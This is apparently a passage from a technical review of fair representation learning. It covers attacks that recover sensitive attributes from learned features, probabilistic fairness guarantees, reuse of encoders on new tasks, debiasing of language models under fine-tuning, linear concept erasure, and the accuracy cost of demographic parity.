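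| Method | How it hides S | Type of features | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Penalty on information | Random bits | Close to guessing at high fairness weights |
| DetBinaryMI | Penalty on information | Rounded bits | Close to guessing at high fairness weights |
| VFAE | MMD penalty | Continuous, random | Close to guessing at high fairness weights |
| ICVAE | Penalty on information | Continuous, random | Close to guessing at high fairness weights |
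| DebiasClassifier | Adversary | Continuous, deterministic | Leaked |
| NVP | Collects S in one number and sets it to zero | Continuous, deterministic | Leaked on all six datasets |
| DeepDomainConfusion | MMD penalty | Continuous, deterministic | Leaked |
| LFR | Prototypes | Continuous, deterministic | Leaked |

For the four leaking methods, the attacker did much better than guessing at many or all fairness weights. VFAE and DeepDomainConfusion both penalise MMD, but only VFAE, which adds randomness, came close to hiding the group. This suggests that the type of features mattered more than the penalty, although the two networks also differ in other ways. DetBinaryMI, which rounds its features and adds no randomness, also did well, so rounding can be enough.

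LFR is the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues. The software library used in the experiment returned the same continuous values each time instead of drawing a category at random. The result therefore confirms that releasing a list of probabilities is dangerous, but it is not evidence against releasing one randomly drawn category per person.

The theorem does not explain all the leaks. It does not apply to NVP, which sets one number to zero and so can give different people the same features. It also does not apply to a version of DebiasClassifier with ReLU activations, yet the attacker recovered S from that version's features about equally well at every fairness weight. Imperfect training can leave information about S in the features even when the design would allow its removal.

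The decisions gave little indication of how much sensitive information remained in the features. All eight methods achieved similar compromises between accuracy and fairness on most datasets. On COMPAS, DebiasClassifier did best, and its decisions were mostly fair at high fairness weights, but its features still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues explain that when group and outcome are correlated, a model that predicts the outcome badly will also treat the groups alike. A builder who tested only such a model would wrongly attribute the model's results to the features.

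This matters because simpler methods are enough if the only goal is fair decisions. Cerrato and colleagues consider the division of duties the one advantage unique to fair representations, and that advantage depends on what other people can do with the features. The four methods that passed were tested against one kind of automated search, so their results are encouraging but not a guarantee. The researchers also recommend testing on data with a known distribution, where the tester can compare an attack's result with the true answer.

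### Limits that hold with a stated probability

Instead of reporting the result of an attack, a builder can try to prove a limit that holds with high probability. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, let the builder choose a limit ε on the parity gap and a permitted failure rate δ. The method must satisfy:

P(largest parity gap of any model ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

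The gap refers to the whole population the builder sampled from, and the probability refers to the drawing of that sample. With δ = 0.1, if 100 builders each drew their own sample and ran the method, at most about 10 should end up with features that break the limit. Whether a particular encoder meets the limit in that population is fixed once it is released.

An answer of "No Solution Found" counts as a success under the guarantee. If 80 of the 100 builders got that answer, 10 of the 20 encoders released could be unfair without breaking the guarantee. A regulator should therefore ask how often the method returns an encoder. In the 2025 experiments, it returned one at least 90 percent of the time.

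The 2023 version uses the mutual-information bound from *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* instead of adversaries. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.2 on the Adult data, the information about sex had to stay below 0.0044. The true amount is too hard to calculate, so the method limits a larger quantity instead. The low threshold and this substitution together removed so much information that the measured gap was close to zero and income predictions were relatively poor.

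Luo and colleagues therefore relaxed the threshold to 0.32 for Adult, more than 70 times higher, even though they now wanted a gap of at most 0.08. In tests on Adult and a set of face photographs, the relaxed method kept the gap below 0.08 at least 90 percent of the time, with accuracy comparable to other methods. But they acknowledge that relaxing the threshold gives up the formal guarantee.

In 2025, Luo and colleagues replaced the information bound with the adversary and confidence interval described earlier. In their experiments, they used 90 percent of the training data to fit the encoder and then the adversary, and the other 10 percent for a single test.

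A builder whose encoder fails the test must not keep trying new encoders on the same test data, because an unfair one may pass by chance. If each of 20 unfair encoders had an independent 10 percent chance of passing, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one passed.

A larger test sample doesn't make up for an adversary that falls short of the best possible one, because the interval then narrows around a value that is too low. A small shortfall is harmless if the upper end of the interval is at least that far below ε. If ε is 0.1 and the upper end is 0.08, for example, the adversary can fall short by up to 0.02. But the builder can't measure the shortfall, and Gitiaux and Rangwala's results show that a trained adversary can fall short by 0.7. Luo and colleagues train their adversary from scratch on a fixed encoder, which is safer than relying on the one from training. They also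 assume a test sample large enough for the usual normal approximation.

They compared the method with six others, including the adversarial encoder of Madras and colleagues and FARE, the decision-tree method of Jovanović and colleagues. On Adult and Heritage Health, they hid gender and set limits from 0.04 to 0.16. On California census data, they hid marital status, which had five categories, and set limits from 0.16 to 0.48. For every setting, they trained each method on 20 random training sets, with δ = 0.1.

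The new method and FARE both stayed within the limit at least 90 percent of the time on all three datasets. The other five methods did not do so consistently. Several met the limit on the data used to choose their settings but exceeded it on new data, most often when the limit was strict or when the new model's task was to predict the sensitive attribute itself. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, the new one usually predicted best.

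Twenty runs is a small sample for checking a failure rate of 10 percent, since even a method that never failed in them could have a true failure rate of about 14 percent. The measured rates also cover only the models the researchers trained, not every model a data user might try.

Strict limits can also leave little information for prediction. With ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01 on Adult, the method returned no encoder unless the builder added a large safety margin during training. With a suitable margin, it returned one in at least 90 percent of runs, but a model using the features ranked a random high earner above a random low earner only 59 percent of the time. With a wider margin, this fell to 50 percent, which is chance level.

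### Categories and continuous features side by side

The evidence favours categories for proof and inspection, and continuous features for accuracy when the limit on unfairness is loose. For the rows on new tasks, Jovanović and colleagues built features from the Heritage Health data, used them to predict five medical conditions, and compared FARE with three continuous methods. The table gives the range of accuracies over the five tasks, using the best continuous method for each task.

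| | Categorical | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a limit | Count the people in each category | Assume an optimal adversary or a well-behaved distribution |
| Attack by automated search | Both methods close to guessing at high fairness weights | Two of six methods close to guessing at high fairness weights |
| Best accuracy on the original task | At most 1.5 points below raw data (FARE) | Usually better than FARE under the same limit |
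| New tasks, measured gap up to 0.20 | 67.4% to 79.3% | 73.0% to 79.8% |
| New tasks, measured gap up to 0.05 | 63.0% to 78.7% | 65.3% to 78.7%, with no result on one task |
| Inspection | Tree cells have readable conditions | Numbers have no obvious meaning |

The choice between the two forms matters less for leakage than it seems to. In the attacks, random continuous features protected sensitive information as well as bits did, and all the features that failed were deterministic and finely detailed. Cerrato and colleagues did not attack FARE, but it passed Luo and colleagues' tests.

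The clearest advantage of categories is that they allow proved limits, although these can be loose. In the test on new tasks, the FARE features with a measured gap of up to 0.20 had certificates between 0.48 and 0.73. Luo and colleagues also found that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the limit they wanted. Their own method can aim for a chosen limit directly, but a regulator who accepts its result also has to trust the adversary. Jovanović and colleagues point out that continuous methods that estimate the features' density can also give limits for finite samples, but only under restrictive assumptions about how smooth that density is.

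The evidence on accuracy is mixed, partly because each team tested its own method against others. Jovanović and colleagues found that FARE's tradeoffs between accuracy and fairness were at least as good as those of continuous methods. Luo and colleagues found that their continuous features usually predicted better than FARE's, especially under strict limits. Their comparison may have put FARE at a disadvantage, because they had to adjust its settings indirectly to reach each limit, and it often gave the same certificate for several limits.

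For unforeseen tasks, when the permitted gap was 0.20, the best continuous method was more accurate than FARE on all five conditions, by 0.5 to 5.6 percentage points. At 0.05, FARE was at least as accurate on all five, and on one of them no continuous method reduced the gap that far. So the extra detail in continuous features was useful mainly to users who could tolerate more unfairness. All five tasks come from one dataset, and results from one tree method may not hold for every kind of category.

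Tree cells are easier to inspect because a bank can read the conditions that put an applicant in a cell. Cerrato and colleagues describe neural fair representations as opaque. They find them hard to justify for important decisions based on tables of data, where other methods often predict as well or better. Long binary codes are also categories, but they are no easier to read than a vector of numbers. Even a readable condition, such as being over 24 with a degree, doesn't show how many people from each group meet it, so an inspector still needs a sample of people whose group is known.

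## Reuse on new tasks: what the experiments show

Tests of reuse measure both accuracy and fairness on a transfer task, one that the builder did not use in training, because features that hide the sensitive attribute are of little use if they also hide what the data user needs to predict. In most tests, researchers first act as the builder, training an encoder and freezing it. They then act as a data user who ignores fairness, train an ordinary model on the encoder's features for the transfer task, and compare it with a model trained on the raw data.

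### From income to age

Zemel and colleagues ran a small test of reuse in 2013. They removed age from the Adult data and trained their prototype encoder to hide sex while predicting income. They then trained a linear model to predict age from each person's list of prototype probabilities. This model's accuracy was less than 7 percent below that of a linear model trained on the original columns, and it reduced discrimination, the difference between the average scores of men and women, by more than 97 percent.

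The fall in discrimination follows almost automatically from the design, because equal average probabilities across groups give any linear model equal average scores across groups, whatever the task. Equal average scores don't guarantee equal approval rates once a data user applies a cut-off, and the test did not measure approval rates.

The accuracy result is more informative, because the encoder never saw anyone's age. It still covers only one extra task on one dataset.

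### One encoder for ten medical conditions

Madras and colleagues ran a much larger test on the Heritage Health data. They trained their adversarial encoder to hide whether a patient was over 70, aiming for equalized odds with respect to an index of the risk of death. The objective rewarded preserving the patient's data but not predicting the index. They then froze the encoder and trained small neural networks on its features, with no fairness objective, to predict insurance claims for the ten most common groups of medical conditions. Each group affected between 9 and 60 percent of patients.

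The baselines were a model trained directly on the raw data and features taken from three other networks. The first was an ordinary network trained to predict the index. The second had a penalty for unfair decisions about the index. The third had an adversary that received only the network's decisions and the true outcomes, not the features.

The table shows the difference between the age groups' false positive rates plus the difference between their false negative rates, for three of the conditions and on average.

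| Condition | Raw data | Ordinary features | Features from penalised model | Adversarial features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joints and spine | 0.280 | 0.323 | 0.373 | 0.188 |
| Metabolic disorders | 0.510 | 0.579 | 0.436 | 0.439 |
| Skin and autoimmune disorders | 0.324 | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.155 |
| Average of all ten | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.232 | 0.158 |

The adversarial features gave the fairest predictions for seven of the ten conditions and came close to the best for the others. Madras and colleagues put the average improvement in fairness over raw data at about 20 percent, but the ten results they list imply about 40 percent. Accuracy fell only slightly more than with the other features.

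Ordinary features were the fairest for skin and autoimmune disorders. Madras and colleagues suspect that a model can predict some conditions well without using anything that stands in for age. A builder who doesn't know the future tasks cannot rely on ordinary features being fair, since they led to a difference of 0.579 for metabolic disorders.

The adversarial features were safer but still needed checks, since a combined difference of 0.439 is large. The adversary had compared patients with the same value of the risk index, and the theorems on multiple tasks imply that protection for one outcome may not carry over to another.

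### Why a fair model can contain unfair features

The penalised model made fairer decisions about the risk index. But a new model trained on its features was hardly fairer than one trained on ordinary features, because the penalty applied only to the penalised model's final decisions.

Suppose the network's last hidden layer describes each patient by two numbers. The first is the severity of the patient's illness, plus 1 if the patient is over 70. The second is 1 if the patient is over 70 and 0 otherwise.

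| Patient | Severity | First number | Second number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 75 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Aged 50 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the network subtracts the second number from the first, its decision depends only on severity. When severity has the same distribution in both age groups, the penalty is zero, and training has no further effect on the features. But anyone who receives the features can read a patient's age group from the second number. A new model that predicts arthritis will use that number if arthritis is more common among older patients.

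An adversary that receives only decisions has the same limitation. In the experiment, features trained against such an adversary had an average difference of 0.249, about the same as ordinary features. An adversary given both numbers would immediately recover the age group, so the encoder would have to remove that information.

A company therefore can't assume that a model's internal features are suitable for other teams just because the model passed a fairness audit. The audit covers one way of combining the features, and another team will combine them differently.

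### Learning from many tasks at once

A builder who already serves several customers can train the encoder on all their tasks. *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning* (Oneto, Donini and colleagues) presents a method for this. The method is meant to prevent discriminatory transfer, in which a model that seemed fair on earlier tasks becomes unfair when someone adapts it to a new one.

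Each task has its own people and outcomes. All tasks share one encoder, but each has its own final layer, which turns the features into predictions. Training minimises the average over the tasks of:

prediction loss + γ × distance between the groups' features

The builder sets γ, the weight on fairness. The distance is either MMD, the measure of similarity within and between groups described earlier, or the *Sinkhorn divergence*, which is based on moving one group's points onto the other's so that the sum of the squared distances moved is as small as possible. The builder needs S and the outcomes for every training task, but for a new task the data user only has to train a final layer.

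Oneto and colleagues prove a limit for future tasks when the distance is MMD². With probability at least 1 − δ:

average distance on future tasks ≤ average distance on training tasks + C₁ × L × B × √(r/T) + C₂ × √(ln(1/δ)/T)

Here T is the number of training tasks, r is the number of features, B limits the size of the inputs, L limits how sharply the encoder's activation function responds to them, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. With 20 features, √(r/T) is 0.5 for 80 tasks and 0.1 for 2,000. If a builder instead learned a new representation for each task, the error would shrink as the number of people in that task grew, and that number is often much smaller than the number of tasks a large builder serves.

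The theorem avoids the impossibility results by assuming that future tasks are drawn at random from the same pool as the training tasks. A credit bureau that has trained on tasks from a hundred lenders could apply the theorem to another lender of the same kind, but not to a hospital. The limit applies to the average over future tasks, so the result on an individual task can be much worse.

It also takes a great many tasks to make such a limit useful. Oneto, Donini and colleagues, in *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations with Theoretical Guarantees*, analyse a linear version of the method and give the constants. Their bound concerns the squared distance between the groups' average features, which cannot exceed 4 under their assumptions. One of its error terms is:

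96 × ln(8r²/δ) / T

For one of the datasets, with 22 input columns and 139 schools as tasks, this term alone is about 7.8 at 95 percent confidence, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take nearly 11,000 schools. The theorem explains why additional tasks help, but evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

In those experiments, Oneto and colleagues trained the encoder on every task except one, froze it, and fitted a final layer to 70 percent of the data for the remaining task. They tested the result on the other 30 percent and repeated the procedure 30 times. Gender was the sensitive attribute in all three datasets:

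- exam scores of 15,362 pupils at 139 London secondary schools, with one task per school;
- grades of 5,000 students at the University of Genoa in ten first-semester exams;
- 100,000 film ratings by 943 users of the website Movielens.

The table shows the results on new tasks for a small nonlinear network that did not receive gender as an input. The gap is the difference between the sexes in how often the model predicts each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. For yes-or-no predictions, this is the parity gap.

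| Data | No fairness: error | Gap | Madras and colleagues' method: error | Gap | Sinkhorn method: error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 7.7% | 0.088 | 12.9% | 0.023 | 10.2% | 0.017 |
| University | 9.1% | 0.175 | 12.9% | 0.160 | 11.6% | 0.115 |
| Films | 7.9% | 0.128 | 11.4% | 0.018 | 9.8% | 0.008 |

The Sinkhorn method was more accurate and fairer than the adversarial one on all three datasets. On the university data, however, the older adversarial method of Edwards and Storkey beat the Sinkhorn method on both measures, with an error of 11.0 percent and a gap of 0.101.

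The protection can also be limited, as on the university data, where the Sinkhorn method removed only about a third of the gap. The encoder had only ten exams to learn from, but that can't fully explain the result, because a linear network reduced the gap on the same data from 0.075 to 0.009. The nonlinear network predicted more accurately than the linear one, with 11.6 percent error against 16.0 percent, but left much more unfairness.

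Fairness was also somewhat weaker on new tasks. The Sinkhorn method's gaps on the tasks used in training were 0.006 for the schools, 0.074 for the university and 0.004 for the films, and they were one and a half to three times as large on new tasks. A builder who reports only the gaps on existing customers' tasks will therefore tend to understate the gap for the next customer.

### The task used in training is a poor test

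Most research on fair representations doesn't test them on new tasks. Pouget and colleagues point out that many methods train the encoder on one outcome and then evaluate it on the same outcome. They call this outcome the *proxy task* because it stands in for all the tasks data users might have.

They argue that this form of evaluation rewards features that are useless for other tasks. Suppose a model predicts income from fifty features. The builder could replace all fifty with the model's yes-or-no prediction without changing the reported accuracy or fairness. The replacement would be easier to certify, since a single yes-or-no feature allows only four decision rules: follow it, reverse it, approve everyone or approve no one. But it would give a team that wanted to predict commuting times almost no useful information.

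Pouget and colleagues built a benchmark called TransFair from two well-known datasets to test features on other tasks. One contains 183,896 working people from the 2014 census survey of California, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The other contains 218,415 Heritage Health records, with age above or below 60 as the sensitive attribute. Each dataset has one proxy task and four transfer tasks, which range from closely related to the proxy task to almost unrelated.

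They measure the relationship by the share of people with the same yes-or-no answer in both tasks. A share of 100 percent means the tasks are identical, and they treat 50 percent as a sign of independence. They also require an ordinary model trained on the raw data to predict clearly better than guessing and to have a parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5, so that there is some unfairness to remove. The table shows the proxy task for each dataset and the transfer tasks most and least related to it.

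| Task | Agreement with proxy task | Accuracy from raw data | Parity gap from raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census: income above $50,000 (proxy) | 100% | 80.0% | 0.065 |
| Census: earnings | 86.3% | 84.2% | 0.066 |
| Census: weeks worked | 54.5% | 82.1% | 0.054 |
| Health: risk index (proxy) | 100% | 75.1% | 0.358 |
| Health: metabolic disorders | 70.3% | 78.4% | 0.394 |
| Health: miscellaneous conditions | 50.0% | 78.4% | 0.201 |

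Pouget and colleagues trained five methods on the proxy tasks, each with many settings. One was FARE, the decision-tree method described earlier, and the other four use neural networks. For every version of the features and every task, they trained a small neural network five times and reported its average accuracy and largest parity gap.

All the methods did reasonably well on closely related tasks and much worse on weakly related ones. On the health data, some of the supposedly fair features led to larger parity gaps than the raw data did. Such features can still meet a loose limit on the gap, because the limit applies to the worst model anyone could train on them. A model trained for accuracy on raw data usually has a gap well below the largest gap the raw data allows.

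The figures in the table suggest how this can happen. Predictions of the risk index have a gap of 0.358 between age groups, compared with 0.201 for predictions of the miscellaneous conditions. An encoder trained on the index may discard the medical details that distinguish patients with those conditions and keep information closely tied to age. A new model would then have to rely on that information.

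When Pouget and colleagues trained FARE directly on each transfer task, it reached a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness on all of them, so the unrelated tasks were not inherently too difficult. The gap between these results and those from features trained on the proxy task generally grew as the transfer tasks became less related to the proxy task.

Results on the proxy task were also a poor guide to which method would do best on other tasks. FARE seemed best overall on the proxy task, which the methods had trained on, but on some other tasks, such as predicting commuting time, a neural method called sIPM-LFR did as well or slightly better. A regulator or customer comparing builders should therefore ask for results on several tasks that the builders did not choose.

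### Training signals that belong to no task

If training on one outcome makes the features too narrow, a builder can instead train them to reconstruct the original data. Pouget and colleagues note that many well-known methods give reconstruction a weight of zero.

To measure the effect of using an outcome, the experiments include a version of FARE built without one. It puts people with similar data in the same cell by minimising the average squared distance between each person and the cell's mean, while still mixing the groups.

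This version did significantly better on tasks weakly related to the proxy task, but worse on closely related ones. The same change helped two neural methods only slightly on some tasks, such as predicting weeks worked. Their features remained inadequate on others, such as the miscellaneous medical conditions.

One reason may be that reconstruction error is averaged over all the columns. If one column out of fifty determines who has a certain condition, an encoder can lose that column and still reconstruct the other forty-nine with hardly any change in the average error, but the features will be useless for predicting that condition. Training the encoder to predict the condition would preserve the column, but the builder doesn't know that anyone will want to predict it.

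Reconstruction also makes FARE's features harder to certify. The original method used at most 200 cells in these experiments, while the new version used up to 12,800. Above about 200 cells, each cell contains too few people for the builder to prove a limit on the parity gap. A more detailed tree can therefore serve more tasks, but without the guarantee that makes trees attractive.

The builder can combine signals. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a combination may often work best, which seems sensible for a company that knows its most important tasks but expects others. In the medical experiments of Madras and colleagues, however, reconstruction alone worked better than reconstruction with a prediction term. Neither result shows which mixture a particular builder should use. The TransFair results are also limited to two datasets, one fairness criterion (demographic parity), and small neural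 networks as the data users' models.

### Frozen features and fine-tuned ones

Large pretrained models have made shared features common. One organisation trains a network on a huge collection of text or images, and thousands of others use it for their own tasks. There are two ways to do this, with very different consequences for fairness.

With *frozen* features, the data user passes its text or images through the unchanged network and trains a new model on the output. This report has assumed this arrangement so far. If the features satisfy a limit on the parity gap for the user's population, any model that relies only on them satisfies it too.

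With *fine-tuning*, the data user starts from the builder's weights and continues training the encoder to reduce the error on the user's own task. The encoder is then no longer the one the builder measured, so no limit on the old features applies to the new ones.

A one-line encoder illustrates the difference:

z = income rank + w × group

Income rank is the rank within the applicant's own group. With w = 0, z contains no information about the group, so a data user who receives only z cannot recover any. Suppose a bank fine-tunes this encoder on past loans, and group A repaid more often than group B at every income rank. A small change in w then reduces the bank's prediction error, so ordinary training moves w away from zero, and z again contains information about the group. This can happen without the bank intending it or even knowing which column caused it. Real text has no column for the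 group, but names, dialect and topics can carry the same information.

Fine-tuning also requires the raw text or images, and a data user who has the raw data can ignore the builder's features. A company that sends its customers' letters to a provider and gets frozen features back still has the letters, so the guarantee covers the company only if it agrees to use the features alone.

### Does debiasing survive fine-tuning?

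Early tests on language models gave mixed results. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) examined whether a builder could reduce bias once and let others fine-tune the model without fairness measures of their own. They started from RoBERTa, a language model, and trained it on a first task while reducing bias. They then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned the whole network in the ordinary way.

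One of the tasks Jin and colleagues studied was hate speech detection. Classifiers for this task often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim", because words for certain groups appear frequently in hateful posts. To counteract this, the researchers measured how much a prediction changed when they removed such a word, and penalised large changes. For other biases, they used an adversary trained to recover the sensitive attribute from the features.

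The simplest test used half of a collection of posts from the social network Gab for debiasing and the other half for fine-tuning. The template test in the table uses artificial sentences that mention different groups, and adds up how far each group's false positive rate is from the overall rate. The news test uses 25,000 harmless newspaper sentences that mention the groups. The last column gives the difference in false positive rates between posts that mention a group and all posts in the Gab data.

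| Training | Template test (lower is better) | News sentences classified correctly | Difference on Gab posts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 21.5 | 68.6% | 35.6 |
| Extra first stage without debiasing | 17.7 | 75.4% | 37.4 |
| Debiasing first, then ordinary fine-tuning | 10.0 | 81.4% | 34.3 |
| Debiasing during fine-tuning | 4.8 | 84.1% | 18.7 |

Part of the benefit carried over. Debiasing the model before fine-tuning more than halved the score on the template test, although an extra stage of training without debiasing produced a third of that improvement. On real posts from the same source, debiasing beforehand barely changed the gap, while debiasing during fine-tuning nearly halved it. This was the easiest case for transfer because both halves of the data came from the same collection. Jin and colleagues report that the benefit also carried over to different tasks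 and sources, but that the results became less stable when they debiased one model for several biases.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) were more sceptical in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They tested whether stereotypes a language model learns from internet text carry over into its behaviour after fine-tuning. If this carry-over were the main cause of unfair behaviour, cleaning the pretrained model should help every later user. They found that cleaning may not help after fine-tuning, and that selecting the fine-tuning data carefully is more promising.

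But the data user's own data did not explain everything. Steed and colleagues also found that simply changing how often certain words occur together in the fine-tuning data had no effect if the model had been pretrained. So neither the builder nor the data user can solve the problem alone.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies examined models at different stages. Jin and colleagues debiased a model while training it on a labelled task, often one close to the later task. Steed and colleagues considered the general-purpose model before any such training. A correction aimed at a particular error, such as flagging every mention of Muslims, is more likely to carry over to a similar task than a general reduction of stereotypes is to an arbitrary one. In both cases, the data user who fine-tunes the model still has to test the result, a duty that fair representations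 were supposed to remove.

### Erasing what a linear model can find

A provider who doesn't want to retrain a large network can instead edit its output with *concept erasure*, which removes information about an attribute from existing features. INLP, an early method, trains a linear model to predict S, removes the direction in the features that the model uses, and repeats until linear models can no longer predict S. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, removes this linear information exactly and in a single calculation, as Shi and colleagues note in their comparison of methods.

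The calculation rests on a simple condition. Linear models can't predict S any better than a constant guess if every feature has zero covariance with S:

Cov(Z_j, S) = 0, for every feature j

For two groups, this is equivalent to both having the same average for every feature. LEACE meets this condition with the smallest possible change to the features, measured by average squared distance.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features. The first averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, while the second averages 0 in both. LEACE sets the first feature to its overall average for everyone and leaves the second unchanged. If the features were correlated, it would use both to calculate the correction. The correction depends only on the features, so the data user needs no information about S.

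LEACE is fast, and it works for any later task because it doesn't use an outcome. But it only prevents linear models from predicting a person's group. It would leave the earlier table of incomes and rents unchanged because both columns already had the same average in each group, even though together they identify everyone's group.

As with other methods that match only averages, even a linear model can produce a large parity gap once the data user adds a cut-off. Oneto and colleagues constructed an example for their own linear method. In one version of it, the model's scores are distributed as follows:

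| | Score | Share of group |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | −1 | 10% |
| Group A | 0.11 | 90% |
| Group B | 1 | 10% |
| Group B | −0.11 | 90% |

Both groups have an average score of about 0, but a bank that approves everyone with a score above 0 approves 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B. Oneto and colleagues think such cases are uncommon. They give a formula for detecting these cases and report that the extra gap the formula allows was below 0.05 in many real datasets. A builder can check this gap for a known model but not for every model customers might train.

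Experiments on text confirm that linear erasure leaves a lot of information about the sensitive attribute in the features. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared several debiasing methods on frozen features from pretrained language models. One task was to classify the sentiment of tweets, and the other was to predict a person's occupation from a short biography. The sensitive attribute was dialect (African American or Standard American English) for the tweets and gender for the biographies. After training each model, they trained a neural network to predict the sensitive attribute from the model's final features. The gap in the table is the difference between the groups' true positive rates, combined over all outcomes and given in percentage points.

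| Method | Tweets: gap | Attacker's accuracy | Biographies: gap | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 38.8 | 87.9% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| INLP (linear erasure) | 14.4 | 86.7% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
| Three adversaries | 9.6 | 78.8% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Contrastive training | 11.9 | 54.2% | 15.7 | 76.3% |
| Model that uses S openly | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 | 100% |

INLP reduced the attacker's accuracy by only about one point on the tweets and less than half a point on the biographies. It still reduced the gap substantially on the tweets, because the prediction model could no longer use the most obvious information about dialect. A provider who looked only at that gap would greatly overestimate how much dialect information had been removed from the features.

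Contrastive training, the researchers' own method, moves people with the same outcome closer together and mixes people from different groups. It hid dialect almost completely, so that attempts to recover it did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Yet its predictions were no fairer than those of the model that used S openly, and on the biographies they were slightly less fair than with no debiasing. Across all the methods, the correlation between how well a method hid S and how fair its predictions were was 0.07 for the tweets and −0.22 for the biographies.

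Shen, Han and colleagues conclude that fair features do not imply fair predictions. This doesn't contradict the proved limit on the parity gap, because they measured true positive rates, which can differ between groups even if the features contain no information about S. They also measured one model per set of features, while the limit applies to the worst model anyone could train. A model that knows S can use it to equalise error rates, but features that reveal S also allow another user to discriminate freely. Their correlations come from only a few methods, so the exact values mean little. A builder therefore has to measure both the leakage and the fairness criterion the regulator chose.

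### New classifiers on text and image features

More recent experiments by Shi and colleagues are closer to the situation of a provider with many customers. They froze existing text and photo networks and trained a small encoder on the networks' features to remove dependence on the sensitive attribute. A provider could offer such an encoder as an add-on without retraining the large model.

On the tweets, the distance covariance method removed more unfairness than linear erasure did. It reduced the score gap to 8.4 points, compared with 17.8 for INLP and 17.4 for RLACE, a related linear method. INLP also lowered accuracy by almost nine percentage points, while RLACE raised it slightly.

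As reported earlier, the score gaps on the Adult data and the photographs rose only a little when Shi and colleagues replaced the original classifier with a new one that had no fairness penalty, but the full results are less uniform. The gaps below are in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs.

| Data | True positive gap: no debiasing | Original classifier | New classifier | Score gap: no debiasing | Original classifier | New classifier |
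|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| Biographies | 15.6 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Tweets | 39.0 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Wavy hair in photographs | 29.1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 48.1 | 18.0 | 19.5 |

Where debiasing had removed a large gap, the new classifier restored very little of it. The improvement in true positive rates remained 98 percent intact on the tweets and 92 percent intact on the biographies and photographs. But where the original improvement was small, replacing the classifier eliminated it. The true positive gap for bank deposits and the score gap for biographies both ended slightly larger than they were with no debiasing. Accuracy changed by at most 0.65 percentage points.

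These results support the reuse of frozen text and image features by many teams that predict the same outcome with their own models. They do not cover new outcomes, because the new classifier predicted the same outcome the encoder was trained to predict. The TransFair results give reason to expect a larger deterioration on an unrelated task. The medical imaging experiments of Jones and colleagues did not test new tasks either, since they examined changes in the data.

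A provider that wants to sell debiased text or image features for general use would therefore need to repeat the test of Madras and colleagues on its own model. It would freeze the encoder, choose outcomes not used in training, including some unrelated to the training task, and report the gaps for each. If customers may fine-tune the encoder, the provider's results apply only to the encoder before fine-tuning, and each customer has to test its own final model.

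## What separating the duties costs in accuracy

A bank that switches from raw data to fair features usually predicts less accurately. Part of the loss comes from enforcing parity, and would also occur if the bank trained its own model on raw data under the same requirement. The rest comes from dividing the work between a builder, a data user and a regulator, and only this part is a drawback specific to fair representations.

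### What parity costs under any method

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated the least that exact demographic parity can cost. If both groups receive the positive decision at the same rate, then:

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference in base rates

In the loan example, where 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B would repay, a bank that approves half of each group must be wrong about at least 10 percent of each. Any other shared approval rate would add at least as many errors in one group as it removes from the other, so the two error rates always sum to at least 0.2.

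In the Adult training data of McNamara and colleagues, 30.8 percent of men and 11.1 percent of women earn more than $50,000, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.197. In their ProPublica data, 58.7 percent of African-American defendants and 43.9 percent of other defendants reoffended, so the minimum is 0.148. These limits apply to fair features, fairness penalties and separate thresholds.

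The limit gives both groups equal weight, so the overall error can be much lower if most of the mistakes are about the smaller group. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men. A model that was right about every man and wrong about 19.7 percent of women would satisfy parity with an overall error of 6.4 percent.

If the regulator tolerates some parity gap, the minimum falls by the size of that gap. The bank in the original loan example has a gap of 0.12 and is wrong about 20 percent of applicants in each group. Its error rates add up to 0.40, while the minimum is 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08. Most of its errors therefore come from imperfect information about them, not from any conflict with parity.

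The same is true of real models. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on the Adult dataset with an adversary trained to predict sex from the last hidden layer, and varied the weight on the adversary.

| Weight on adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Difference between them | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
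| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

Even without an adversary, the sum was well above 0.197, so the theorem did not require further loss. Removing most of the gap raised the overall error by only 0.9 percentage points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then added 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by just 0.004, so a builder who pushes training this far loses accuracy that parity doesn't require. At a weight of 50, the network misclassified about 12.4 percent of women, which is worse than predicting a low income for every woman.

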